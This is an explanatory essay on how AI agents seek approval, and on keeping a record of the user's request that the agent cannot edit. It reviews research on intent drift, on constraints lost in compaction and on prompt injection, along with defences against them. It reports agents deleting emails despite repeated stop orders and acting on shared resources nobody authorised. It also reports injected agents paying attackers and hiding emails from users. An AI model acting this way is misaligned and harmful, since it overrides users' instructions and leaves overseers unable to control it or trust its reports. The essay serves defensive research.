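# Keeping an independent record of what the user asked an AI agent to do

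## Requests, restatements and approvals

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term "AI agent" for a system that combines a language model with ordinary software in order to run external tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a computer's command line. An agent with access to a hotel account, for example, can cancel a booking itself instead of explaining how to cancel it, as a chatbot would. Because an agent acts with its user's accounts and files, a misunderstanding can lead it to send an email or delete a folder against the user's wishes. The usual safeguard is to make the agent ask before it does anything important. A proposed addition is an independent record of the user's request, which is a copy of what the user wrote, stored where the agent cannot reach it. Whoever answers the agent's question can then compare the request with what the agent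 is about to do.

### How an agent acts and asks

An agent's model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names an operation and gives its arguments, for instance `cancel_booking(id="H-2207")`. The program around the model, called the harness, reads the call, runs it and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model uses to work out its next step. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times in one task. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which tools to call and when, based on its interpretation of the user's prompt.

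An approval step comes between writing the call and running it. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes the sequence in its documentation. The model proposes an action, such as writing to a file. The harness checks the call against a policy and, if the policy requires review, saves its state and waits for a person to approve the call, edit it, or reject it with feedback. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval steps of this kind in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined.

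The approver, who decides whether the call may run, can be the user, a colleague or a second model. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the Auto-review feature sends requests to act outside the sandbox (the restricted area in which the agent normally works) to a separate agent. OpenAI says it separates the two because developers optimise the main agent for finishing the user's task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Michael and Roesner found that the five commercial agents they examined mostly relied on either frequent prompts to the user or model reviewers that users could barely inspect or control.

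Approvers of either kind make two types of error. The miss rate is the share of unauthorised actions an approver lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of authorised actions an approver refuses. Judging an approver requires both rates, since one that refuses everything has a miss rate of zero.

### Why the approver reads the agent's words

Approval prompts vary widely in what they show the approver. Wang and colleagues sorted the prompts in production systems by content. The least detailed contain only the question "Allow this action?", while others show the raw command, a command with an explanation of its risk, a comparison of a file before and after the change, or an outline plan. The Model Context Protocol recommends confirmation prompts but leaves their design to each application.

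Sometimes the model itself asks the user for confirmation, so it also chooses how the request is worded. In its 2025 system card for o3 Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, OpenAI wrote that it aims to have the model ask for confirmation before steps such as submitting a purchase or sending an email.

In other systems, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the harness creates the approval prompt and fills part of it with text the agent wrote. When the model requests a command, its tool call includes a `command` field and a `description` field. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, developers can display both to the user who decides whether to approve the command. The sample prompt in Anthropic's permissions guide has the line "Run the test suite" above the command, `npm test`.

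The description is useful because the exact operation is often hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, although approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration lists under that name. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) attributes the difficulty to the low level at which actions happen. A program starts, a file changes or a network request goes out, perhaps in encoded form, and nothing in the event explains its purpose. The agent can supply a purpose in plain English, and so, in Weng's phrase, "the human approves a summary the agent writes". That is too strong for the Claude Code prompt, which shows the command directly under the summary, but it fits reasonably well for an approver who cannot read commands or has stopped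 reading them.

### Four versions of one task

By the time an agent asks for approval, its task may exist in up to four versions. The request is what the user wrote, including any later corrections. The agent produces the others. The restatement is its paraphrase of the task, or its description of what it is about to do. The plan is the list of steps it intends to take. The tool call is the exact operation it submits, and is the only version that changes anything outside the conversation.

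Suppose a user writes, "Cancel the hotel for 12 May but keep the flight." The agent finds a hotel and a flight booked under a single trip and restates the task as "Cancel the May trip." It then submits two calls, one to cancel each booking. An approver who sees these calls under "Cancel the May trip" finds that they match the task. The agent made the mistake when it restated the request, but the approver can't see this because "but keep the flight" doesn't appear on the screen.

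The agent can also restate the request correctly and then take the wrong action. For example, it might write that it will cancel the hotel and leave the flight alone, then submit the flight's booking number for cancellation, either by mistake or because a web page it read contained an instruction to do so.

| What goes wrong | Restatement | Tool call | Comparison that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
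| The restatement differs from the request | "Cancel the May trip" | Cancels the hotel and the flight | Request with restatement |
| The action differs from the restatement | "Cancel the hotel for 12 May, keep the flight" | Cancels the flight | Restatement with tool call |

Comparing the user's request directly with the tool call catches both errors. It also avoids a false alarm when the agent restates a request to cancel a hotel as "Cancel the May trip" but then cancels only the hotel, as the user wanted. The direct comparison is harder, though, because a call may identify a booking only as `H-2207`, which has to be translated into "hotel, 12 May" without relying on the agent. In trusted rendering, software outside the agent computes this description from the actual tool call. Action binding then ties the approval to that one call, so that nothing else can run under it.

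Plan verification means checking the agent's planned steps against the request, and its later actions against the plan. The first check can find "cancel the flight" in the plan before any step has run.

Sometimes an approver needs more than the exact call and the user's request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, an approver needs to know both the user's restriction and the file's history.

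### What makes a record independent

An independent record is a copy of the request that the agent can neither write nor edit. The harness may keep the user's sentence in the model's context, and the agent may paste it into a notes file and again at the top of a ticket for the approver. If the agent has misread the task, both of its copies can be wrong in the same way. A single line in a log that only the harness can write to is therefore a better record than all three copies.

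In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply an idea from login security to approvals, under the heading "Independence, not count". A password and a one-time code are supposed to be two separate proofs of identity, but if someone types both into the same phishing page, they count as only one against that phisher. Whether proofs are independent depends on where they are kept and who can get at them. Kodathala and colleagues define the agent's reach as its memory and context, every tool it can invoke, every surface it reads or writes (including the chat with the user), the machine it runs on and any credentials on that machine. This wide definition covers a file on the agent's own computer even if nobody told the agent it was there.

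Letting an agent read the record of a user's request does little harm, because reading the request doesn't give the agent the power to change it. A one-time code is different, since an agent that can read the code can use it. For the record of a request, the first write matters as much as any later edit. If the agent passes the request to the log, the log holds a restatement, and locking it afterwards doesn't change that. The copy has to come directly from the channel in which the user typed.

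### The argument and its premises

The case for keeping such a record, and for judging an agent's plans and actions against it, rests on five premises.

1. Restatements depart from requests.
2. An approver who sees only the restatement will often miss the departure.
3. Comparing the request with the plan or the action reveals it.
4. The request contains enough to judge by.
5. Whoever oversees the agent can keep the record out of the agent's reach.

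An agent's restatement can depart from the user's request because of intent drift or prompt injection. In intent drift, the agent's working version of the task moves away from what the user currently wants, with no attacker involved. This can happen in long tasks because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) describes compaction, the common remedy for this limit: the model summarizes its work so far, the harness drops most of the earlier history, and the agent continues from the summary, often without anyone having read it. The agent may then be working from a restatement in place of the original request. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them.

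The second premise depends on who is approving. In the hotel example, a user who approves their own agent's actions remembers wanting to keep the flight, at least for a while. By the fortieth prompt of the afternoon they may have forgotten, and Hossain and colleagues would therefore show the reviewer the original restriction word for word rather than rely on a reconstructed memory. A colleague or a reviewing model would have no memory of the restriction at all.

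The comparison is useful only if a person or program makes it. The checker must block actions the user didn't request and allow those the user did. If it stops the unrequested flight cancellation but also stops the requested hotel cancellation, the user is left with a hotel bill.

Wang and colleagues dispute the fourth premise. They argue that user prompts are rarely precise enough to serve as the standard for judging an agent's actions, and that relying on them this way is "building on sand". "Fix this bug" leaves open which changes the user would accept. "Read the file and follow its instructions" gives the user's authority to whoever wrote the file. Even the hotel sentence, which is unusually clear, leaves open whether the agent may accept a cancellation fee. A scope statement, an explicit sentence on which objects or actions the permission covers, can close some of these gaps. The objection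 also applies to restatements. A paraphrase of a vague request may sound more definite, but the added precision is a guess unless the agent asked the user or found the answer in a reliable source.

Keeping the record out of the agent's reach is partly an engineering problem, and existing products already provide some of the necessary separation. According to Anthropic's guide, the Claude Code program enforces permission rules, and instructions in a prompt do not change what the program allows. The program, rather than the model, could also keep the record of the request. But this protection depends on the settings. Claude Code saves some permission rules in a folder inside the user's project, and in the mode that skips permission prompts, the agent can write to that folder without asking.

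### The case for relying on the restatement

The rival view is that a good restatement serves an approver better than the user's raw words do. Users seldom state a request as clearly as in the hotel example. A user might write "can you sort out May", then "no, the second one", then "the meeting's back on, so leave the flight", and finally "ok, go". An approver couldn't check an action against "ok, go" alone. The restatement "Cancel the hotel for 12 May, free of charge until tonight; the flight stays" is shorter and clearer than the exchange. It reflects the user's correction and includes the deadline for free cancellation, which the agent looked up and the user may not have known.

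Approvers also have limited patience. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up reviewing logs and reasoning traces because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. Hossain and colleagues want approvers to see the user's own words, but they accept that a complete chronological log leaves the reviewer to work out which earlier steps matter to the current one. Besides being brief, a restatement shows what the agent has understood, so a user who reads "Cancel the May trip" before anything has happened can object.

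Much of this counts against showing approvers a full log, but an independent record doesn't require one. The record needs to hold only what the user wrote, which is usually a small part of the text in a long session, and an approval prompt can show the agent's summary beside it. People still disagree about how far to trust the summary when approvers see nothing else. The rival view assumes that the agent restates the request well, but an approver cannot tell a good restatement from a bad one, such as "Cancel the May trip", just by reading it. Someone who thinks bad restatements are rare may accept that risk to spare approvers the extra reading, though the trade-off looks worse when the agent reads many web pages and emails written by strangers.

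## How an agent's version of the task drifts from the request

Outdated instructions are one cause of intent drift. In the hotel example, the user asks an agent to cancel the hotel and keep the flight, then writes an hour later: "The meeting's back on, but I'm taking the train. Keep the hotel and cancel the flight." An agent that still acts on the first message will get both bookings wrong. An agent can also lose a goal or a restriction during a long run, even though the user never changed it. It may also guess at details the request leaves out.

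### Instructions the user has replaced

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built IntentFlux, a benchmark for requests that change during a conversation. They treat a request as a set of goals. The user can add, delete or replace goals, and the current request is the set after the latest change. In the hotel example, the second message replaces both original goals.

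The benchmark starts from existing tasks with their own graders, including programming, school mathematics, database queries, summaries and tool calls. Zhang and colleagues split each task into goals and generated a dialogue in which a simulated user reaches exactly those goals indirectly. Sometimes the user gives a different value, such as another programming language, and corrects it later, or adds a constraint and then withdraws it. The researchers kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade. At the end, the simulated user asks for the answer without repeating what it should contain. For comparison, a clean version of each task gives the model all the final goals in one message.

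The dialogues have three difficulty levels, which differ in how much outdated material they contain. In a trial on 627 tasks, the hard dialogues averaged 37 turns, with about two replaced values and two or three withdrawn constraints. The table shows the share of 125 test tasks that each of eight models solved completely.

| Model | Clean | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
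| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74 of the 125 tasks from the clean request and 23 from the hard dialogues. The clean scores look low partly because 42 of the tasks ask for summaries or descriptions of data, which graders mark on a sliding scale, and the benchmark counts anything short of full marks as a failure. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of these 42 tasks in either condition. It solved 79 of the other 83 from the clean request, for an overall score of 0.632, and 33 from the hard dialogues.

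Long conversations are harder for models even when the request stays the same, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control with Qwen3.5-122B to separate the effect of length from that of the changes. The simulated user gave all the final goals in the first message and then confirmed in each later turn that nothing had changed. The model's mean score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734, close to the 0.778 it reached from a single message. In dialogues with the same number of turns where the user did change the request, it scored 0.469. Length therefore explains little of the loss except in mathematics, where the model scored 0.667 over multiple turns whether or not the user changed anything, compared with 0.952 from a single message.

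When the researchers read through individual failures, they found that agents often left out goals the user had deleted, but still made other errors. In tool calls, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong argument. For instance, a user might move the last night of a hotel stay to 14 May, and the agent might enter the 14th as the first night. An approver who saw only "Changed to 14 May, as requested" would have no reason to object.

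The size of the loss varies a lot between tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) put six changes into each conversation: two new details, two corrections and two switches to a different task. On school mathematics, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. On 50 real software repairs it fell from 86% to 80%, or three repairs, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost nothing. Three other models dropped to zero on the repairs, but several agents ran out of tool calls, which is a different problem from following old instructions. The hard condition of IntentFlux is best read as a stress test. It shows that models released this year can go badly wrong when users change their minds often, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens in ordinary use.

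### Goals that fade over a long run

An agent can depart from a request even if nobody changes it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, to tell the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails from stakeholders put pressure on the model to pursue the opposite goal. The experiment resembles prompt injection because the pressure came through material the agent read, but none of the messages directly instructed the model to change its goal.

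The drift score measures how much less of its budget a model invested in line with its goal under this pressure than without it. A model that invested 80% in line with the goal without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic system prompt, which included the phrase "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case.

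In another version, the model had to pursue profit for a while as a means to the emissions goal and then switch back. Longer periods of pursuing profit produced more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. Models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy shares they shouldn't have. Text length alone doesn't seem to be the cause, since filler text of the same length produced much less drift. Arike and colleagues suspect that models imitate the pattern of their own earlier actions, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

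At the end of the runs that combined the detour with outside pressure, the researchers asked each model what its goal was. The models that had drifted most also misstated the goal most often, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of its runs. This result bears most directly on approvals, because GPT-4o mini's restatement would often have matched its trades, and an approver would have needed the original instruction to see that both were wrong.

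Newer models do much better on the same test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran it on models from the GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 families, and all of them kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave each model a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and ran it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

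Some of this apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt stated that its budget included the shares it already held. Recovery also depended on the setting. Most models recovered from the bad history in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first. Still, the takeover test shows a risk in letting one agent continue another's work, because the second agent reads the first one's mistakes as part of its own past.

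Menon and colleagues also tested replacing the goal itself. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. This test probably exaggerates how easily an agent would overlook a user's correction, which is more conspicuous than a silent edit.

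Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the goal has disappeared from the material the agent is working with, as when an agent loses the instruction "keep the flight". In binding drift, the goal is still there but the agent has lost track of which object it refers to, as when an agent still means to cancel the hotel but submits the flight's booking number.

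When Arjmandi switched off the component that stored a game-playing agent's plan, the agent's rate of abandoning the plan rose from 0.00 to 1.00. The evidence is thin because it comes from one game, with only two usable runs in the altered condition, and the agent never completed a level. It also demonstrates only commitment drift, since the surrounding code prevented binding errors. The distinction is still useful for deciding what a record can do. An approver can detect commitment drift by checking the user's words for a goal that has gone missing, but detecting a binding error, such as a booking number that doesn't belong to the flight, requires a lookup outside the agent.

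### What compaction leaves out

The best-documented way an agent loses a restriction is compaction, the automatic summarising of a long history. Harnesses usually trigger it when the context reaches 90–95% of the model's limit. Anything the summary omits is lost unless the agent can find it elsewhere, such as in a file.

In February 2026, an AI assistant called OpenClaw apparently began clearing out old mail in the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the assistant lost the instruction. It kept going after she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW".

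Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete Yue's emails, while a speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) told a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. Yue herself attributed the deletions to compaction. That can explain why they started, but hardly why the agent did not obey three new messages.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation under controlled conditions. They told an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until the user said so. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the harness compacted it into a summary. They then sent a scripted message that asked the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions.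 Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the restriction.

In a wider test, the same researchers inserted constraints into long transcripts and found that only 17% survived compaction on average. The best current agents would probably retain more. Most of the summarising models were small or open, and each constraint appeared once, at the top of a very long transcript that the researchers had often assembled from separate sessions on similar topics.

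In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary preserved 81% of them. Summaries left out 6% of the statements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can rediscover what it is building by reading its own files, but nothing in a folder shows that the user said to leave it alone.

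Repeated compaction makes this worse because each summary builds on the last. Salle and colleagues gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per compaction, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. For the two models with the largest contexts, scores barely changed when the harness compacted earlier, so a developer watching only the scores might not notice that the rules were missing. A missing rule doesn't prove that the agent broke it, though, and in these runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

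*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break it. The models never broke the rule while it remained in view. After one compaction, which Chen had set to produce very short summaries, they broke it 30% of the time. For one model, GLM-5.1, the violation rate was 60% when the summary left out the rule, and adding the rule back to the same summary reduced the rate to zero.

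Chen also found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, but did not raise them when the same rule was in the system message, which the harness left intact. Such systems can therefore already protect text from being summarised, but they protect the developer's instructions and not the user's.

### Details the agent fills in

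Sometimes the detail was missing from the user's original request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about an automated approver for the company's coding agent, gives two examples adapted from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In the other, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

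Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but takes a step the user wouldn't have approved, such as using a password it happened to find. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The agent that searched for "my job" may have thought it had found the right one, or settled for the closest match to get the task done.

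Guessing of this kind is common when instructions are vague. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting stale branches. They wrote each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how exactly it identified the target, and how much harm a mistake could do, while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong object, went further than necessary, or did both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted.

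Those percentages don't describe everyday use, since only one of the 32 versions was fully explicit and the researchers had switched off approval prompts. The more informative findings are that vague targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong object, and that signs a mistake would reach a live, shared system hardly made agents less willing to act.

A wrong guess can also affect all of an agent's later work. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) examines an earlier benchmark in which models lost roughly 30% of their performance when users revealed a task bit by bit. The simulated users didn't correct a model's mistaken assumptions, so its interpretation drifted further from what they meant. This is another reason to show users a restatement of their request early on.

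An approver sees different evidence for a guess than for a lost restriction. If the agent is about to delete emails that Yue told it to leave alone, the approver can find that instruction in the record. But if a user says "Cancel my job" and the agent guesses which job to delete, the approver can see only that the user never named the job in the tool call, which is at least a reason to ask.

### A record of the current request

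A copy of Yue's first message would have been enough to stop the agent's first deletion. But for the traveller who has switched to the train, an approver with only the first message would wrongly refuse to let the agent cancel the flight and wrongly allow it to cancel the hotel. The record therefore has to include every later message from the user, in order, such as Yue's "STOP OPENCLAW".

Even with a complete set of messages, someone still has to work out which ones apply now. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of helping a model do this, again using Qwen3.5-122B, on dialogues of medium difficulty. The scores are means that include partial credit, so they can't be compared with the shares of fully solved tasks in the earlier table.

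| What the model worked from | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The dialogue as it stood | 0.367 |
| A rolling summary (Deep Agents) | 0.354 |
| A compacted history (OpenHarness) | 0.392 |
| The dialogue and a maintained list of active requirements (StateForge) | 0.467 |
| The dialogue and the true final requirements | 0.549 |
| The final requirements alone, in one message | 0.778 |

Compressing the history hardly helped. A summary can include both an old value and its replacement, or preserve a plan the agent based on an instruction that no longer holds. StateForge, the researchers' own system, has a second model update a list of active requirements after each user message. When the user withdraws a requirement, the system also removes any conclusions that depended on it. StateForge raised the score by 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.171).

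The list format may contribute little. In a separate rerun, StateForge scored 0.428 and a plain recap that used as many model calls scored 0.441, but the test was too small to show which was better. A model with 9 billion parameters did about as well in the second model's role as one with 122 billion, though models with 2 or 4 billion did clearly worse.

Even when given the true final requirements, the model reached only 0.549 while the old dialogue remained in its context. This is a reason to give the current request to an approver as well as to the agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' inbox experiment also supports this. When the user repeated the restriction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. The rule was in the agent's context in all 13, so something other than the agent would have had to enforce it.

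Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested a design that comes close to an independent record. A small model picks out the constraints in the user's messages and keeps them in a separate register, which the harness attaches to each compacted summary. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, a mistaken restatement by the agent can't enter the register. The register captured 90% to 95% of the constraints in the three kinds of transcript tested, and models then complied with them at least 93% of the time in multiple-choice tests.

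A record that strict can omit context needed to interpret the user's words. A reply such as "no, the second one" can't be understood without the list of options the agent had just displayed. A usable record would need to include that list, clearly marked as the agent's text. It would also need to handle withdrawals, because a record that only adds constraints will eventually enforce some that the user has dropped.

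Any list of active requirements restates the user's request, even if a separate model writes it. The difference between StateForge's score and the score with the true requirements roughly indicates how much errors in such a list lower performance. It is safer to keep the user's messages word for word and link each item on the list to the message it came from. Then an approver who reads "flight: cancel" can check it against "Keep the hotel and cancel the flight", and anyone allowed to amend the list can use the original message to correct it.

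## How injected text rewrites an agent's goal

An agent that has drifted from the user's request usually describes what it is doing honestly, so an approver who has the user's message can spot the mistake. Prompt injection is harder for the approver to detect, because planted text that changes the agent's goal can also change what the agent reports about that goal.

### Instructions and data in one stream

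A language model reads the developer's instructions, the user's request, the agent's own earlier steps and the output of its tools as one sequence of text. Labels mark the source of each part, and developers train models to rank the sources. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranking proposed by OpenAI that puts the developer first, then the user, then the agent's own plans, and tool output last. But a model learns this ranking from examples and can misapply it. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model may then mistake a planted instruction for a command from the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls a model that plans from web pages "inherently vulnerable" to this.

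Models can't ignore every instruction in tool output, because many are useful. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. *AgentDyn* and *No More, No Less* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, therefore both mix helpful instructions with ones the agent should disregard. To tell them apart, the model has to rely partly on wording that an attacker may have chosen.

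### What an injected agent reports

Sometimes the agent adopts the planted goal and sincerely reports that it did what the user asked. In a test in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to pay a December bill that an attacker had altered to send the money to another account. The agent paid the attacker and, because it had followed the bill it was given, reported the bill as settled.

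In other cases, the user can't tell from the agent's report what happened. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which still looks normal to the user.

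The competition recorded 8,648 successful attacks. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a judge model also scored the agent's final reply as showing no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could see the conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to trigger, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Gray Swan, the company that runs the competition, has since repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

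Newer models can still be vulnerable. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tested eight models, including versions of GPT-5.4, on 215 scenarios with subtle injections. The attacks succeeded 32% to 81% of the time when nothing guarded the agent. These figures aren't comparable with the competition's, which include every participant's failed attempts.

An agent can describe an attack correctly and then carry it out. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports runs in which the model wrote that a planted objective was untrusted and then called the tool that fulfilled it.

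The first premise, that restatements depart from requests, still holds when there is an attacker, but an approver can no longer count on seeing the departure. Most of this evidence concerns reports written after the action, but an agent could presumably mislead an approver beforehand in the same way. Comparing the request with the restatement is often enough to catch drift, but to catch injection the approver has to compare the request with the tool call itself.

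### Checking each step against the user's task

Many early defences looked for text that resembled an attack. A task-alignment check instead tests whether an instruction or tool call serves what the user asked for. The attacker can reword the planted text but cannot edit the user's message. Jia and colleagues' Task Shield, an early example, uses a language model to make the check:

1. When the user writes a message, the model extracts the tasks in it and adds them to a list.
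2. When the agent writes something or a tool returns text, the model extracts every instruction it contains, including implied ones. It treats a proposed tool call as an instruction too.
3. The model scores how much each instruction contributes to each of the user's tasks, from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores.
4. If the total is zero, Task Shield flags the instruction and reminds the agent of the user's tasks. If the instruction is a tool call, Task Shield also blocks it.

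In the hotel example, the list would contain "cancel the hotel for 12 May" and "keep the flight". A call that looks up the bookings would score well because the agent needs the result. A call that cancels the flight should score zero on both tasks, so Task Shield would block it whatever the agent had written about it.

The list comes only from the user's messages, as an independent record would, but the published procedure only adds to it. If the user asks to cancel the hotel and later writes "Keep the hotel and cancel the flight", the task of cancelling the hotel stays on the list, and a call to cancel the hotel booking would still score above zero.

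Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated travel, office, banking and Slack settings. With GPT-4o as the agent, the most effective of three standard attacks succeeded in 47.7% of cases without Task Shield and 2.1% with it. Under attack, the agent completed 50.1% of the users' tasks without Task Shield and 69.8% with it. Banking was the weakest area, with 6.3% of attacks still succeeding. The attacks used fixed wording, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to Task Shield, which itself relies on a language model.

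In 2025, Meta released a related check, Agent Alignment Checks, as part of LlamaFirewall, its open-source security software for agents. It audits the agent's written reasoning for signs that its goal has changed. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *LlamaFirewall* as "still experimental". A check on reasoning also needs to cover the tool call, because in some of He and colleagues' runs the model rejected an attack in writing and then carried it out.

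### Newer checks and harder tests

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look stronger than it is. In tests by He and colleagues on an agent based on the small model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average. The most successful adaptive attack, which revises the planted text after each failure, worked 41.8% of the time. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect with PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. It stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones.

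He and colleagues' own defence, RETA, trains the agent to make the alignment check itself. Before each tool call, the agent has to identify any text meant to redirect it and explain how the call follows from the user's task alone. RETA reduced the average success rate of six kinds of adaptive attack to 2.9% on Qwen3-4B (seven of 240 runs) and 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B (nine of 240). The researchers had chosen these cases because the undefended agent was vulnerable in them. RETA also made some agents so cautious that they rejected data the user's task required.

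ActGuard, a system built by Wang, Gu and colleagues, looks for the text that caused an agent's unexpected action. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it is likely to need next. If it then chooses a tool it didn't predict, ActGuard hides passages the agent has read, one at a time, to measure how much each one contributed to that choice. A second model decides whether the suspect passages contain an attack, and if they do, the agent chooses again without them. In tests with three agent models, ActGuard stopped about as many attacks as the best earlier defences, and the agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without an attack.

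*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) takes most of the decision away from language models. It checks where an action is going, such as the recipient of an email or the account for a payment. It accepts a destination that the user named. It also accepts one that a tool returned in a dedicated field, such as an email's sender field, unless it also appears in free text, where an attacker could have written it. Under AgentDojo's standard attack, no action reached an attacker's destination in any of the 12 combinations of model and setting. Attacks from *AutoDojo* also failed, but Ma and colleagues had optimised them against a different defence, so the result doesn't show what an attacker targeting SPILLWAY could achieve.

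A value can come from a trustworthy source and still be the wrong one. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested 50 attacks that used wrong values, and a simple check on where each value came from let all 50 through. The paper's system compares each value with what the user intended. In a separate replay of rewritten AgentDojo tasks, it blocked all 20 attacks but also refused 5 of 20 legitimate actions.

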